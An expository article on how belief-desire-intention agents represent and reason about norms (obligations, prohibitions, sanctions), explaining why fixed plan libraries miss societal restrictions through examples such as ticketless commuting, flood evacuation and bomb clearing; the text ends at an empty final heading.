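# Why fixed plan libraries cannot anticipate every societal restriction, and how norm reasoning is added to goal-directed agents

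## Goals, plans and norms in an agent

In computer science, an agent is a program that senses its surroundings and acts on them by itself in pursuit of goals. Many agents choose among plans that a programmer wrote in advance, rather than working out what to do from scratch. An agent that works among people or other programs is also subject to their rules. For example, a train passenger needs a ticket, and a rescue team must not evacuate people into an unsafe district. The programmer may not have known these rules when writing the plans, and the rules may change later. For about thirty years, researchers on multi-agent systems (systems in which several agents interact) have looked for ways to let an agent reason about rules as well as goals.

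Much of this work starts from the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, trace this design to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who saw humans as planning agents. Rao and Georgeff later formalized Bratman's notions in logic, and a family of programming languages implemented them as data structures.

Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true about the world, itself and other agents, and they can be incomplete or wrong. Desires, which programmers mostly call goals, are the states of the world the agent would like to bring about. Desires can contradict one another, as when an agent wants to be in the office at nine and also wants to stay at home. Intentions are the desires the agent has committed to pursuing, and they must be consistent with one another. In a running program, an agent generally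 has an intention once it has picked a plan and started on it.

### What a plan contains

"Plan" has a narrower sense here than in ordinary speech. In most BDI systems, as Agiollo and Omicini note, the plans exist beforehand and the agent does not compute them while it runs. They sit in a plan library, which Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2020), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, describe as the agent's know-how. A plan has three parts:

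- a trigger, the event that makes the plan worth considering, such as a new goal or a change in the agent's beliefs;
- a context condition, a test on the agent's beliefs that must hold before it may use the plan;
- a body, the sequence of steps, each of them either an action or a further goal (a sub-goal).

*BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) gives an example plan for flood response. The trigger is a new belief that flooding in area X has reached a medium level. The context condition requires X to be a high-risk area, such as one containing a hospital or primary school, and requires two other areas, Y and Z, that are not high-risk. The steps in the body are to isolate X, evacuate everyone from X to Y, and send emergency services from Z to X.

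X, Y and Z are variables, and a choice of values for them is a binding. The library's single plan therefore covers many courses of action. On a map with five areas outside the high-risk category, there are ten ways to fill in Y and Z for each flooded X, because the plan also requires Y to come before Z in a fixed order. A rule against evacuating people into one particular area would rule out only some of those bindings.

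### Getting to work

A more everyday case comes from Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*. An agent has the goal of going to work and four plans for it. It can walk, if the distance is small. It can use a ride-sharing service. It can drive, if it has a car. Or it can take public transport, which means going to the station, boarding the train, waiting until the train arrives and getting off. In Jason, a widely used BDI programming language, the driving plan looks roughly like this before any rules come into it:

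`+!goToWork : have(car) <- !drive`

The plan's trigger comes before the colon, its context condition after the colon, and its body after the arrow. Under this plan, an agent that acquires the goal of going to work and believes it has a car will drive.

Researchers draw such a collection of plans as a goal-plan tree. The root is the goal, "go to work", and the four branches below it are plans, of which the agent needs only one. The public transport plan has four actions below it, and the agent has to do all of them in order. If a step is itself a goal, it has its own plans below it. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wants coffee. It can buy good coffee at a shop, use the pod machine in a colleague's office if the colleague is in, or get bad free coffee from a kitchen. The kitchen requires a staff card, so "get a staff card" becomes a sub-goal,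 which the agent can achieve with its own card or a colleague's. The three plans therefore give four complete ways to get coffee.

According to *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021), the tree contains every way the agent has of achieving the task, and a single run of the program is one path through it. When pursuing that goal, the agent performs only acts that appear in the tree. The commuting tree has no branch or step for buying a ticket.

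### One turn of the reasoning cycle

A BDI agent runs in a loop. Bordini and colleagues give algorithms for the loop with their own extended kind of plan, and the ordinary version differs little. A commuter who lives far from work and has no car can serve as an example.

1. **Perceive.** The agent reads its sensors.
2. **Update beliefs.** It adds whatever it newly perceives and deletes whatever it no longer perceives. Each change creates an event. New goals create events too, and on this morning the event that matters is the goal of going to work.
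3. **Find the relevant plans.** The agent takes one event and searches the library for plans whose trigger matches. All four commuting plans do.
4. **Keep the applicable ones.** It tests the context conditions against its beliefs. The distance is not small and there is no car, so walking and driving drop out. Ride-sharing and public transport remain.
5. **Select one.** The choice among applicable plans falls to a selection function, which the programmer can write. Suppose this one compares prices, and picks the train.
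6. **Execute a step.** The plan becomes an intention. The agent picks one of its current intentions, performs the next step (here, going to the station) and starts the loop again.

If the next step in a plan is a sub-goal, it creates a new event. The agent selects a plan for that event, puts it on top of the current plan, and returns to the earlier plan when the new one is done. If an action fails, the agent can go back to the goal and try another applicable plan. Because the agent observes the world again between steps, it can also react to new information partway through a plan.

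The commuter goes to the station, boards, waits and gets off at work. Passengers in this town must have a valid ticket or pay a fine. The agent has broken that rule and, as Winikoff and colleagues observe, has done so unknowingly. Every part of the cycle worked as the programmer intended, but the agent has no belief about tickets, no context condition that tests for one, and no plan that includes buying one.

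The missing rule also distorts the choice in step 5. An agent that decides purely on cost will prefer the train to any option that costs money, because it believes the train is free. Even if it has a car, it will take the train when petrol and parking would cost less than a ticket. An agent that took the rule into account could buy a ticket, knowingly risk a fine by riding without one, or drive.

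### Obligations, prohibitions, permissions and sanctions

In this field, a norm is an obligation, prohibition or permission that a society or organisation addresses to agents. Meneguzzi and colleagues define the three as what must, should not and may be done. The vocabulary comes from deontic logic, which G. H. von Wright and other logicians developed from the 1950s, with an operator for each of the three. *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* describes it as a logic for reasoning about ideal as well as actual behaviour. Agents need to represent both because a program that could represent only its actual behaviour could not detect that it ought to have acted differently.

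The ticket rule is an obligation, whereas a ban on phone calls in the train would be a prohibition. Norms can also take effect and lapse as circumstances change. In the flood scenario, emergency services are obliged to deploy to a high-risk area from a nearby one until the area becomes low-risk.

Permissions get less attention. Winikoff and colleagues leave them out because, they argue, permissions do not constrain behaviour. This is reasonable for a permission taken alone, but a permission can also be an exception to another norm. For instance, many transport systems let small children ride free. Winikoff and colleagues get that effect without a permission by redefining "passenger" to exclude children under five and, outside peak hours, people of 65 and over.

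A sanction is the penalty for violating a norm, here the fine. In *Programming norm-aware agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012), an organisation creates obligations and prohibitions for individual agents while the system is running and sanctions any agent that violates one, so an agent's programmer may not have seen the norms it is subject to.

### The ticket rule in five parts

To write a norm that a program can use, someone has to specify exactly whom it binds, to what, and when. Winikoff and colleagues adopt a format from political science, the syntax that Crawford and Ostrom (1995) proposed in *A Grammar of Institutions* for the statements that make up institutions. It is called ADICO after its five components (the "I" is the second letter of "aim").

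| Component | What it settles | In the ticket rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | whom the norm addresses | a passenger of public transport |
| Deontic | must, must not or may | must |
| Aim | the action or state in question | have a valid ticket |
| Condition | when the norm applies | when riding public transport |
| Or else | what follows a violation | pay a fine |

The norm applies to an agent only when the attributes and the condition both hold. One can easily hold without the other, although they look almost redundant in this example. The four-year-old on the train satisfies the condition but, under the redefinition above, lacks the attribute.

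An aim can be an action or a state. "Have a valid ticket" is a state, which a commuter might reach with a single fare or a monthly pass. When Winikoff and colleagues program the rule, they treat the aim as the action of buying a ticket, which is simpler and a little narrower than the rule as they state it.

The "or else" is the most complex of the five because it usually contains a second norm. The passenger without a ticket must pay a fine, and refusing to pay must lead to a further consequence. According to Winikoff and colleagues, the sequence ends with a punishment that somebody can force on the violator. In their revision of the scheme, *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook*, Frantz and Siddiki (2020) accordingly treat "or else" as a connective between two complete statements. In their example, organic farmers must comply with the farming regulations, or else certifiers must suspend or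 revoke the farmers' certification, or else the US Department of Agriculture may revoke the certifier's accreditation. Each statement applies to a different party. Whether a farmer is actually sanctioned therefore depends on whether the certifier obeys a different norm, and an agent has to guess at that when predicting the consequences of a violation. The commuter's expected fine is likewise an estimate that allows for the chance of not getting caught.

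Crawford and Ostrom define "norm" differently from agent researchers. For them, a statement with all five components is a rule, one without the "or else" is a norm, and one that also lacks the deontic is a shared strategy. Watkins and Westphal (2015), in *People Don't Talk in Institutional Statements*, repeat Ostrom's examples: villagers must not let their animals trample the irrigation channels, or else the owner pays a fine (a rule); anyone who uses the microwave must clean up the mess (a norm); whoever placed a phone call calls back if the line drops (a strategy). By these definitions, the ticket requirement is a rule because it carries a fine, though agent researchers call it a norm.

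### Norms that somebody wrote down and norms that grew

The microwave norm need not be written down. Winikoff and colleagues distinguish legal norms, which a society or group explicitly agrees on, from social norms, which emerge from repeated behaviour. A social norm lasts only while people act on it and the situations it covers still arise. Research on social norms mostly simulates whole societies, whereas work on programming individual agents usually assumes legal norms that the designer states explicitly and builds into the system. Under that assumption, an agent doesn't need to detect when norms form or fade.

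This is a considerable simplification, and Watkins and Westphal illustrate some of what it leaves out. They interviewed 76 people in ten groups that restore oak woodland around Chicago, and tried to identify ADICO statements in the transcripts with standard text-coding software. This failed because people told anecdotes about how things get done, and the components of one statement could be scattered across several interviews. The researchers reconstructed the statements by hand instead. They found that norms without a formal "or else" were common and guided people's actions as meaningfully as rules did. These findings may not apply equally elsewhere, since volunteers and land managers in one region are a narrow sample and a railway company, for example, prints its conditions of carriage. Still, an agent that receives only explicit norms will miss restrictions that everyone around it observes.

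### Norms that an agent can break

A railway could also enforce the ticket rule with a gate that opens only for a valid ticket. Researchers call this regimentation, which means building the environment so that nobody can carry out the forbidden act. If the gate works perfectly, a commuter agent that doesn't know the rule fails to board and falls back on its ride-sharing plan, so the rule holds without the agent representing it. This appeals to designers who cannot tolerate a single violation. It works less well for obligations, because a barrier that blocks actions cannot make an emergency service respond.

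Winikoff and colleagues prefer norms that agents can violate, which they see as flexible constraints. Most agents follow such norms most of the time, which makes behaviour predictable, but agents can still break a norm where it is useless or harmful. Winikoff and colleagues give the example of people who went out during a complete COVID lockdown because they felt they needed to see their family. The drawback is that the norm protects others only when agents choose to follow it, and an agent that expects a low fine may ride for free.

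A norm-compliant agent acts only in ways that satisfy all its norms, even when it could break them. Alechina and colleagues study norm-aware agents, which deliberate about goals, norms and sanctions before selecting a plan. Such an agent can violate a norm and accept the sanction if that serves its overall interests, for example when meeting an obligation would prevent it from achieving an important goal.

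## Why plans written in advance miss a society's restrictions

The commuter rode without a ticket because its plans didn't include buying one. A programmer who knows the rule can fix that in a few minutes, but in *Acting on Norm Constrained Plans* (2011), Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that designers writing plans in advance find it hard to foresee every situation in which an agent might consider them. Norms are especially hard to foresee because they depend on the society the agent ends up in, can change over time, and may even emerge from agents' interactions with one another.

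### The refugee camp

Oren and colleagues give the example of a plan for building a refugee camp after a disaster. The agent gathers intelligence about a site, clears it or outsources the clearing, then builds the camp and the roads. Suppose the designer considered the terrain but assumed fuel would be freely available. If fuel turns out to be limited, the agent may be unable to use the plan at all.

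The proposed remedy is to keep the plan and add a norm, such as a prohibition on driving long distances once the camp is set up. The agent needs long drives only while setting up the camp, and the fuel it saves afterwards may be enough to make the plan workable.

This example is a slightly odd illustration of an unforeseen norm, because the designer overlooked a shortage and the norm addresses it. It better illustrates plan reuse, which Oren and colleagues also care about. Somebody can attach a restriction to a plan without rewriting it, and the agent can then use the plan in conditions its author never considered.

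### The case against hard-wiring

In *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents* (2000), Dignum, Morley and colleagues gave two reasons for not hard-wiring norms into an agent. Changing circumstances can make a norm obsolete or require changes to it, and the agent may have to deal with agents from other systems that follow different norms.

One of their examples is an office where everyone starts at nine. At first, people do this only because they take their children to school beforehand. Then it becomes a standard because it makes meetings easier to plan, and people keep to it during the school holidays too. If many of them later start arriving at eight because they cannot finish their work otherwise, the norm changes without anyone having to announce it. A scheduling agent with nine o'clock fixed in its plans would keep proposing nine after the change, and would also propose it to visitors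 from a firm that starts at seven.

Both reasons favour storing norms as data that somebody can change separately from the plans. This makes norms easier to update, but somebody still has to notice that an update is due, and neither reason explains how the agent finds out about a change. Dignum and colleagues leave that question aside and assume that the norms in their architecture are fixed in advance. Winikoff and colleagues, writing 26 years later, still list changing norms as future work, because handling them would require adding plans to a running agent.

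### Norms that nobody knows yet

Oren and colleagues write in their abstract that plans "cannot possibly account for all possible variations of restrictions" in a society, but in the body of the paper they call it "often infeasible" for a designer to take norms into account beforehand. The weaker wording is easier to defend. Saying that plans "cannot anticipate" every restriction combines three separate claims: some norms are unknown when the designer writes the plans, known norms may combine in too many ways to cover individually, and when two norms clash, a context condition can determine only whether the agent may use a plan, not which norm to break.

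The claims about unknown norms and about combinations concern what a designer can feasibly do with limited time and information. They don't prove that a complete plan library is impossible, since a designer might guess every future norm correctly or write a million plans.

*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) gives an example of a norm that nobody could know in advance. Karli tells an AI agent not to share her medical records. After she marries, she tells the agent that it may tell her husband what prescriptions she takes. Later she has children, and says that it must share her health conditions with them. Karli could hardly have made an exception for her husband before she had a husband. Olson and colleagues think it is difficult, if not impossible, for people to list all the exceptions to their norms up front. People instead add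 exceptions and override earlier norms as they go, so the agent receives a stream of contradictory norms.

A designer can prepare for such gaps with a default that treats whatever nobody has mentioned as either forbidden or permitted. Olson and colleagues find the strict default more reasonable for sharing personal information and the lenient one more reasonable for simple acts such as walking or sitting. A default gives the agent an answer in every situation, but the answer may be wrong. The strict default would be wrong, for example, if Karli is happy for her mother to know about her prescriptions but has never said so.

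### How many plans would it take?

Norms can combine in too many ways for anyone to write a plan for each combination. If a hypothetical agent faces 20 norms, and each can be in force or not independently of the others, there are 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 possible normative situations.

But the designer may not have to write a plan for every combination of norms if each norm affects a different sub-goal. For example, the ticket rule might affect only boarding the train, and a parking rule only leaving the car. For each of the 20 sub-goals, the designer writes one sub-plan for when the norm is in force and one for when it is not. That makes 40 sub-plans, each with a simple context condition, which the designer could write in an afternoon. The goal-plan tree then combines them.

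So the explosion does not come from the number of norms alone. It comes from norms that interact, meaning that the right way to handle one depends on whether another is in force. If the 20 norms fall into groups of *k*, and norms interact only within their own group, the designer needs up to (20/*k*) × 2<sup>*k*</sup> sub-plans:

| How the 20 norms interact | Sub-plans needed, at most |
|---|---|
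| not at all | 40 |
| in 10 pairs | 40 |
| in 4 groups of five | 128 |
| in 2 groups of ten | 2,048 |
| all with one another | 1,048,576 |

These are upper limits, since many situations require the same behaviour and one plan can cover them all. But real norms often have more than two settings. A speed limit can take many values.

The refugee-camp plan gives some reason to expect interaction in practice. All its steps share the same X and Y, so a norm about one step also affects the others. Oren and colleagues use obligations that restrict how the agent performs an action but don't require it to perform the action. In one of their examples, an agent that clears a site itself must do so where X is at most 8 and Y is exactly 2. They also give a rule that brings this norm into force once the agent has gathered intelligence at position (20, 5).

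Together, the norm, the rule and the plan commit an agent that has scouted (20, 5) to a site that it is not allowed to clear itself, though it can still outsource the clearing. If another norm forbade outside contractors, the agent would have no compliant way to finish the plan, even though each norm is harmless alone. The designer would also have had to foresee a norm that exists only because of where the agent chose to scout. The steps also affect each other through fuel, because every drive uses the same supply.

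Winikoff and colleagues had a mild version of this problem when they added a rule for concession tickets, which requires passengers who pay the lower fare to carry proof of entitlement. They had to change the definition of "passenger" in the ordinary ticket rule to exclude concession travellers. They left the rest of the commuting code unchanged, except for the link that triggers the norms, so two interacting norms were quite manageable. Oren and colleagues' case for infeasibility depends a good deal on how densely norms interact in a real deployment, which they do not measure.

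### Which norm to break

A context condition is either true or false. If every available plan would violate some norm, a strict condition rules out all the plans, so the agent does nothing. A lax condition allows them all and doesn't help the agent choose between them.

Oren and colleagues tested this situation in a simulated bomb-clearing task on a grid. The agent's only plan is to scan its surroundings, move to a neighbouring square or stay put, and then do nothing, pick up a bomb or blow one up from up to two squares away. Its norms include an obligation to blow up dangerous bombs, a prohibition on stepping onto one, and a prohibition on causing an explosion within one square of itself.

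If dangerous bombs surround the agent, they are all too close to blow up, and the agent is not permitted to step away. A norm-compliant agent therefore stays where it is. An agent that can weigh violations searches through the possible ways of carrying out the plan. It then steps onto one of the dangerous squares, incurring a penalty of 1, and blows up the bomb on the opposite side, now two squares away, for a gain of 10.

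A designer who had thought of the encircled agent could have written a plan for it by hand, but only by deciding in advance that stepping onto a bomb is the lesser evil. The designer would have had to make a similar decision for every other pair of norms that might clash. Context conditions provide no way to compare violations, although a BDI agent could do so in its selection function.

In this task, most of the benefit came from having norms, and being able to break them added little. The weighing agent acted differently from the compliant one only in cases of encirclement, including variants at the edges and corners of the grid, so it did only slightly better over randomly generated worlds. Oren and colleagues contrast both with an ordinary BDI agent that has the same plan but no norms, which would often wander onto dangerous squares and set off explosions next to itself.

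### Can the designer simply write better plans?

Plans written in advance can cover a society's restrictions in a closed domain. If one company owns all the robots in a warehouse, sets all the rules and seldom changes them, its engineers can list the rules and write them into the plans, which is probably less work than building a norm layer. Even the bomb-clearing world, with its ten rules for creating and removing norms, is small enough for a patient programmer to handle by hand. Oren and colleagues' argument applies to agents whose designers do not control the rules, and it becomes stronger when a domain opens up, for instance when the warehouse begins to admit other firms' robots.

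Another suggestion is to add context conditions to the existing plans, and Olson and colleagues do roughly this. They add one condition to a plan, that a particular person believes the behaviour is permissible, and the agent works out whether it holds from the norms that person has stated so far. The designer can write the plan without knowing the norms, as long as they know that some norm might apply to it. When Karli changes her mind, the result of the condition changes without any edit to the plan.

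Writing a norm into a plan's context condition works for prohibitions but much less well for obligations, because a condition can block a plan but cannot start one. When Karli says that the agent must share her records with her children, this system merely permits the agent to share them if another part of its program proposes doing so. Similarly, if the programmer adds "have a ticket" to the context condition of the public transport plan, a commuter without a ticket drops the train from its options instead of buying a ticket.

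Dignum and colleagues also object that an agent that uses norms as a filter would always obey them where it could. They want the agent to decide whether to obey. For example, an agent might well break a norm against deleting files when it knows that a file contains a virus. The programmer can write "unless the file contains a virus" into the condition, but then somebody has to think of viruses, and every other exception, in advance.

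A more radical proposal is to replace the library with an automated planner, which starts from a goal and a description of the available actions and works out a sequence of actions for the case at hand. If those actions include buying a ticket, the planner can add that step to a plan even if no designer foresaw the need. This deals with missing steps, but the planner still needs the ticket rule and a way to handle clashes. If every norm were an absolute constraint, the planner would find nothing better for the encircled agent than staying put.

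Some planners accept preferences as well as constraints, which brings them closer to handling norms. Oren and colleagues compare their method with a preference-based version of hierarchical task network planning, which builds a plan by breaking a large task into smaller ones. The main difference they see is that the preferences stay the same while the planner works, whereas the norms in force change along the way, as when scouting a site triggers a norm about clearing it. Permissions can also loosen obligations and prohibitions, and these preferences have no equivalent. So a planner can replace the plan library, but the agent still needs a way to keep track of the norms, and the same is true when a language model writes the plans on demand.

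### Leaving the rules to the environment

A ticket gate enforces its rule even on agents that do not know it, and whole markets can work the same way. In *AMELI*, Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) describe software for running electronic institutions, which are settings such as online markets where agents exchange messages under a set protocol. They expect the participants to be self-interested programs from many developers, so the institution cannot rely on good behaviour.

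AMELI therefore assigns each participant a governor, a program that belongs to the institution and carries all the participant's messages. To bid, an agent sends its bid to its governor, which forwards it to the manager of that auction. The manager checks the bid against the protocol and the auction's history. It passes a valid bid to the other traders through their governors, but if it rejects the bid, the governor reports the failure to its agent. In one run, the manager rejected a demand for 0 units at 18 euros from a buyer named BIGWire because it violated a constraint in the market's specification.

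Like the gate, this arrangement binds every participant, however poor its plans are. The operator can change the rules by loading a new specification, without editing the agents' plan libraries. But an agent with outdated plans may keep running into the new rule and never reach its goal.

Organisations of agents can work in a similar way. *Multi-agent Oriented Programming with JaCaMo* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2013) presents the JaCaMo platform, which combines three existing systems: Jason for the agents, Moise for their organisation and CArtAgO for the environment they share. Organisational norms of this kind apply to roles rather than to named agents. In an example from *A Framework for Normative MultiAgent Organisations* (Boissier and Hübner, 2009), any agent that takes on the role of student in a laboratory is obliged to write a thesis.

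Boissier and Hübner use regimentation only for features that the organisation has to preserve. If a group may have just one agent in a role, the software through which agents take on roles blocks a second agent from taking it. For other norms, the software detects when an agent has not complied and makes this visible. Agents then judge whether it was a violation and whether it deserves a sanction, since these judgements take deliberation.

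Regimentation does harm when breaking the rule would be better. If the grid blocked every step onto a dangerous square, the encircled bomb clearer would stay stuck however well it could reason. A system that blocks all deletions also prevents the removal of a virus. Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues (2007), in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, object that most electronic institutions severely limit agents' autonomy in this way. They hold that a violation can sometimes benefit the system as a whole.

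Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, compare regimentation, which makes violations impossible, with enforcement after the fact. Policy makers often favour regimentation because it is conceptually simpler and agents make mistakes. But policy makers also make mistakes and have to write norms under uncertainty, so most people prefer enforcement if the legal system is reliable. Grossi and colleagues add that researchers have rarely studied such assumptions formally. Still, the point about uncertainty seems right. Like a plan designer, a policy maker who rules out an action in advance has to foresee the cases in which it should be allowed.

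Nobody can regiment some norms. Grossi and colleagues mention the rule that borrowers must return library books within two weeks, and imagine a ban on throwing a six with a die. The only way to prevent a six is to forbid throwing the die, unless the system can undo the throw when a six comes up. A database can undo a bad update this way, but a rescue team can't do the same with an evacuation.

The alternative is to let agents break the rule and then respond to the violation. Aldewereld and colleagues add this to electronic institutions. Their system detects violations from agents' visible actions, because it has no access to their internal state, and an agent that smokes where smoking is illegal loses 50 credits. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes that agents supervise one another, since a central authority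 becomes impractical in large distributed systems. It also separates the sanction from the norm, so that circumstances can excuse a violation. In its example, the agent *alice* has three seconds to achieve something and is fined if it fails, unless it is in an emergency. A second agent, *bob*, then has two seconds to apply the fine or face removal from the system. Sanctions of this kind are more forgiving than a barrier, but someone still has to anticipate emergencies when writing the sanction rule.

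Sanctions leave an agent free to break a norm, so the agent needs a way to decide whether to comply. JaCaMo sends an agent an event when it has a new obligation but, as Winikoff and colleagues point out, gives it no mechanism for reasoning about the obligation. If the agent's library has no plan for that event, the agent carries on as before.

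## Recording norms and tracking which are in force

Before an agent can reason about a norm, it must store the norm in a form its program can compare with its beliefs and plans. It must also work out when the norm applies. If no organisation announces the norms, the agent must learn them another way.

### How a norm reaches the agent

The simplest way for an agent to learn of a norm is for somebody to send it. In 2009, Meneguzzi and Luck built Normative AgentSpeak(L), an extension of the BDI language on which Jason is based. It treats norms as ordinary perceptions, so new ones can arrive at any time while the agent is running. As Meneguzzi and colleagues describe it, the agent then either ignores the norm or accepts it and changes its behaviour. Their later system, ν-BDI, keeps norms among the agent's beliefs, so it needs no separate store for them, and an ordinary plan can add or delete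 a norm like any other belief.

Messages can be out of date, and senders may disagree. Criado, Argente and colleagues address this in *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, using an architecture with the confusingly similar name n-BDI. In their example, a firefighter agent hears from three experts, such as its instructor, boss and brigade leader, about a norm to abort a rescue that becomes too risky. The experts rate the norm's importance, or salience, from 0 to 1, and send 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The agent takes a weighted average, giving an expert less weight the further its figure is from the others. The weights are 0.7, 0.425 and 0.675, and the combined salience is 0.64, compared with 0.58 for a plain average.

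This protects the agent from one expert with unusual views, but it handles repeals badly. An expert reports a repeal by sending a salience of 0. If only the second expert has heard of a repeal and lowers its figure from 0.2 to 0, its weight drops to 0.225 and the combined salience rises to 0.65. The combined salience falls, to about 0.1, only when another expert also sends 0.

n-BDI agents learn norms from such messages only. For an earlier version, Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*, also allowed for norms that an agent picks up by watching others, for instance by noticing sanctions or imitating the majority. They treated the recognition itself as a black box.

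Other researchers have worked on what goes inside the box. A popular method waits for a sign that somebody has violated a norm and then works out which norm it was. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) objects that this is difficult, if not impossible, where agents mostly comply, and proposes watching compliant agents instead. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) also learns from compliance. Each agent assumes that the others plan their actions to comply with the norms and know for certain what the norms are. It then applies Bayes' rule:

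P(norm | actions) ∝ P(norm) × P(actions | norm)

For example, an agent commuting in a new town might start with a 10% belief that passengers must buy tickets. It might also expect a passenger to buy a ticket 90% of the time if there is a rule and 10% of the time if there isn't. After seeing one passenger buy a ticket, it puts the chance of a rule at 50%, and after two, at 90%.

An agent that assumes everyone else knows the norms doesn't have to model what each of them believes. But the assumption is false when the others are guessing too, and newcomers who copy one another could become confident of a norm that none of them started with. The agent will also find it hard to tell a norm from a habit by watching, as with Dignum and colleagues' office workers, who all arrived at nine before there was any norm about it.

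### What the record contains

ν-BDI records a norm as a tuple with four parts:

- a deontic formula, which is an obligation (O) or a prohibition (F, for "forbidden") on an action or a state, with optional constraints on its variables;
- an activation condition;
- an expiration condition;
- an identifier.

n-BDI uses seven parts. The ADICO components, which Winikoff and colleagues use for the ticket rule, map onto the two formats as follows:

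| ADICO | ν-BDI | n-BDI |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | a named agent, or a variable for all agents | a role, such as passenger |
| Deontic | O or F | O or F |
| Aim | the action or state, with constraints | the action or state |
| Condition | activation and expiration conditions | activation and expiration conditions |
| Or else | no equivalent | a sanction (and, separately, a reward) |

Splitting the condition in two means that whoever writes a norm must decide exactly when it starts and stops. An agent fulfils a ν-BDI obligation if it does what is required at any time before expiration. If the ticket norm starts when a passenger boards and expires when they get off, a passenger who buys a ticket a minute before arriving has complied. To prevent this, the norm could start at the station entrance and expire on boarding. A duty to hold a valid ticket throughout the ride would be a maintenance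 obligation, which Meneguzzi and colleagues leave for future work.

### From an abstract norm to its instances

The two flood-response norms look like this in ν-BDI:

| | Norm f1 | Norm o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | F evacuate(X, Y) | O deploy(Z, X), where X + 1 ≤ Z ≤ X + 3 |
| Activation | Y is not safe | X is high-risk and clear of people |
| Expiration | Y is safe | X is secured |

Nobody may evacuate people from any area X into an unsafe area Y, and agents must deploy emergency services to X from a nearby area Z. "Nearby" means that Z's number is one to three higher than X's.

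Both are abstract norms, which serve as templates. When the agent's beliefs satisfy an activation condition, the agent fills in the condition's variables to get a specific norm, called an instance. One abstract norm can have several instances at once. In an example from *Nu-BDI* (Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2012), a ban on evacuating people into unsafe areas has one instance for area 3 and another for area 6. Each instance ends when its own area becomes safe.

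The 2015 preprint illustrates the step with an agent that believes area 1 is high-risk, and then learns that area 1 is unsafe and clear of people. The correct instances are:

- F evacuate(X, 1), until area 1 is safe;
- O deploy(Z, 1) with 2 ≤ Z ≤ 4, until area 1 is secured.

Meneguzzi and colleagues give the obligation in this form, but their prohibition has area 2 instead of area 1. This appears to be a slip, since nothing in the example makes area 2 unsafe.

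The agent repeats the check after every change in its beliefs. It adds an instance for each way of satisfying an activation condition, unless it already has that instance or the expiration condition also holds. Then it deletes the instances that have expired. It could consult the abstract norms each time it considers a plan instead of storing instances, but it would then repeat the same work for every plan.

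Here is the whole cycle for one binding of the flood plan, in which the agent evacuates people from area 1 to area 3 and sends help from area 4:

| Step | New beliefs | Norms in force afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | area 1 is high-risk | none |
| isolate area 1 | area 1 is blocked, area 2 is unsafe | no evacuating into area 2 |
| evacuate area 1 | area 1 is clear | no evacuating into area 2; deploy to area 1 from area 2, 3 or 4 |
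| deploy to area 1 | area 1 is secured, area 2 is safe | none |

The agent itself brings the ban into force when it isolates an area, because in this model that makes the next area unsafe. Meneguzzi and colleagues' version of this run lists the duty to deploy one step too early, before anyone has cleared area 1.

If residents return to area 1 before help arrives, the area is no longer clear, but under the 2015 definitions the duty to deploy remains in force because only its expiration condition can end it. In 2012, Meneguzzi and colleagues defined a norm as being in effect only while its activation condition holds, which would end the duty just as people need help again. However, their update algorithm deleted norms only on expiration, which contradicted their definition.

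### One constraint in place of many norms

The range 2 ≤ Z ≤ 4 in the deployment duty is a constraint. Without constraints, a norm's author must write either one blanket norm or a separate norm for every case. Meneguzzi and colleagues give the example of a move to position (X, Y), with X between 100 and 500 and Y between 5 and 45. If positions are whole numbers, one prohibition with that constraint replaces 401 × 41 = 16,441 separate prohibitions.

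Obligations can't be split up this way. Replacing the deployment duty with three separate obligations, for areas 2, 3 and 4, would require the agent to send emergency services from all three areas, when one is enough. ν-BDI therefore quantifies the variables left open in an obligation existentially, so the agent must act for at least one value that meets the constraint. It quantifies those in a prohibition universally, so the agent must avoid every such value. Existential quantification would make prohibitions almost useless, since an agent could comply by avoiding one forbidden position while visiting the other 16,440.

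The 2012 version did not make this distinction. For simplicity, Meneguzzi and colleagues assumed a universal reading throughout, even for a duty to reroute traffic around an unsafe area 2 through an area numbered 3 to 5. Taken literally, this duty required the agent to use all three detours. They did write the universal reading correctly, as "if the values meet the constraint, the norm applies". The formula for prohibitions in the 2015 preprint has "and" instead of "if", which would mean that all values meet the constraint, but the explanation beside it makes the intended meaning clear.

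### How a norm ends

ν-BDI agents also record what became of each norm. As soon as an agent does something forbidden, it notes the prohibition as violated, and as soon as it does something required, it notes the obligation as fulfilled. It can record a prohibition as fulfilled or an obligation as violated only when the norm expires, because until then it could still break the one or meet the other.

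The expiration condition of an obligation therefore works as a deadline. Meneguzzi and colleagues mention a tax that people must pay by a certain date. People who miss the date still owe the tax, but a ν-BDI obligation that expires on that date disappears and leaves only a record of the violation. If the obligation expires on payment instead, the agent still has to pay, but the record never shows that it paid late. A designer who wants both effects could write two norms, one with each expiration condition.

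In n-BDI a norm can lose relevance gradually. The firefighter is certain that it is a firefighter but only 50% sure that the rescue is risky. It multiplies these certainties by the norm's salience, 0.64, so the instance's relevance is 0.64 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.32. The norm expires when the fire is out, so the agent subtracts its certainty that the fire is out. If that certainty is 0.2, the relevance falls to 0.12. If it is 0.32, the relevance falls to zero and the agent drops the norm, even though it believes the fire is probably still burning. Criado and colleagues chose this formula for simplicity and note that others would fit. Multiplying the relevance by the chance that the fire is still burning, for example, would leave 0.22.

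### Norms that create other norms

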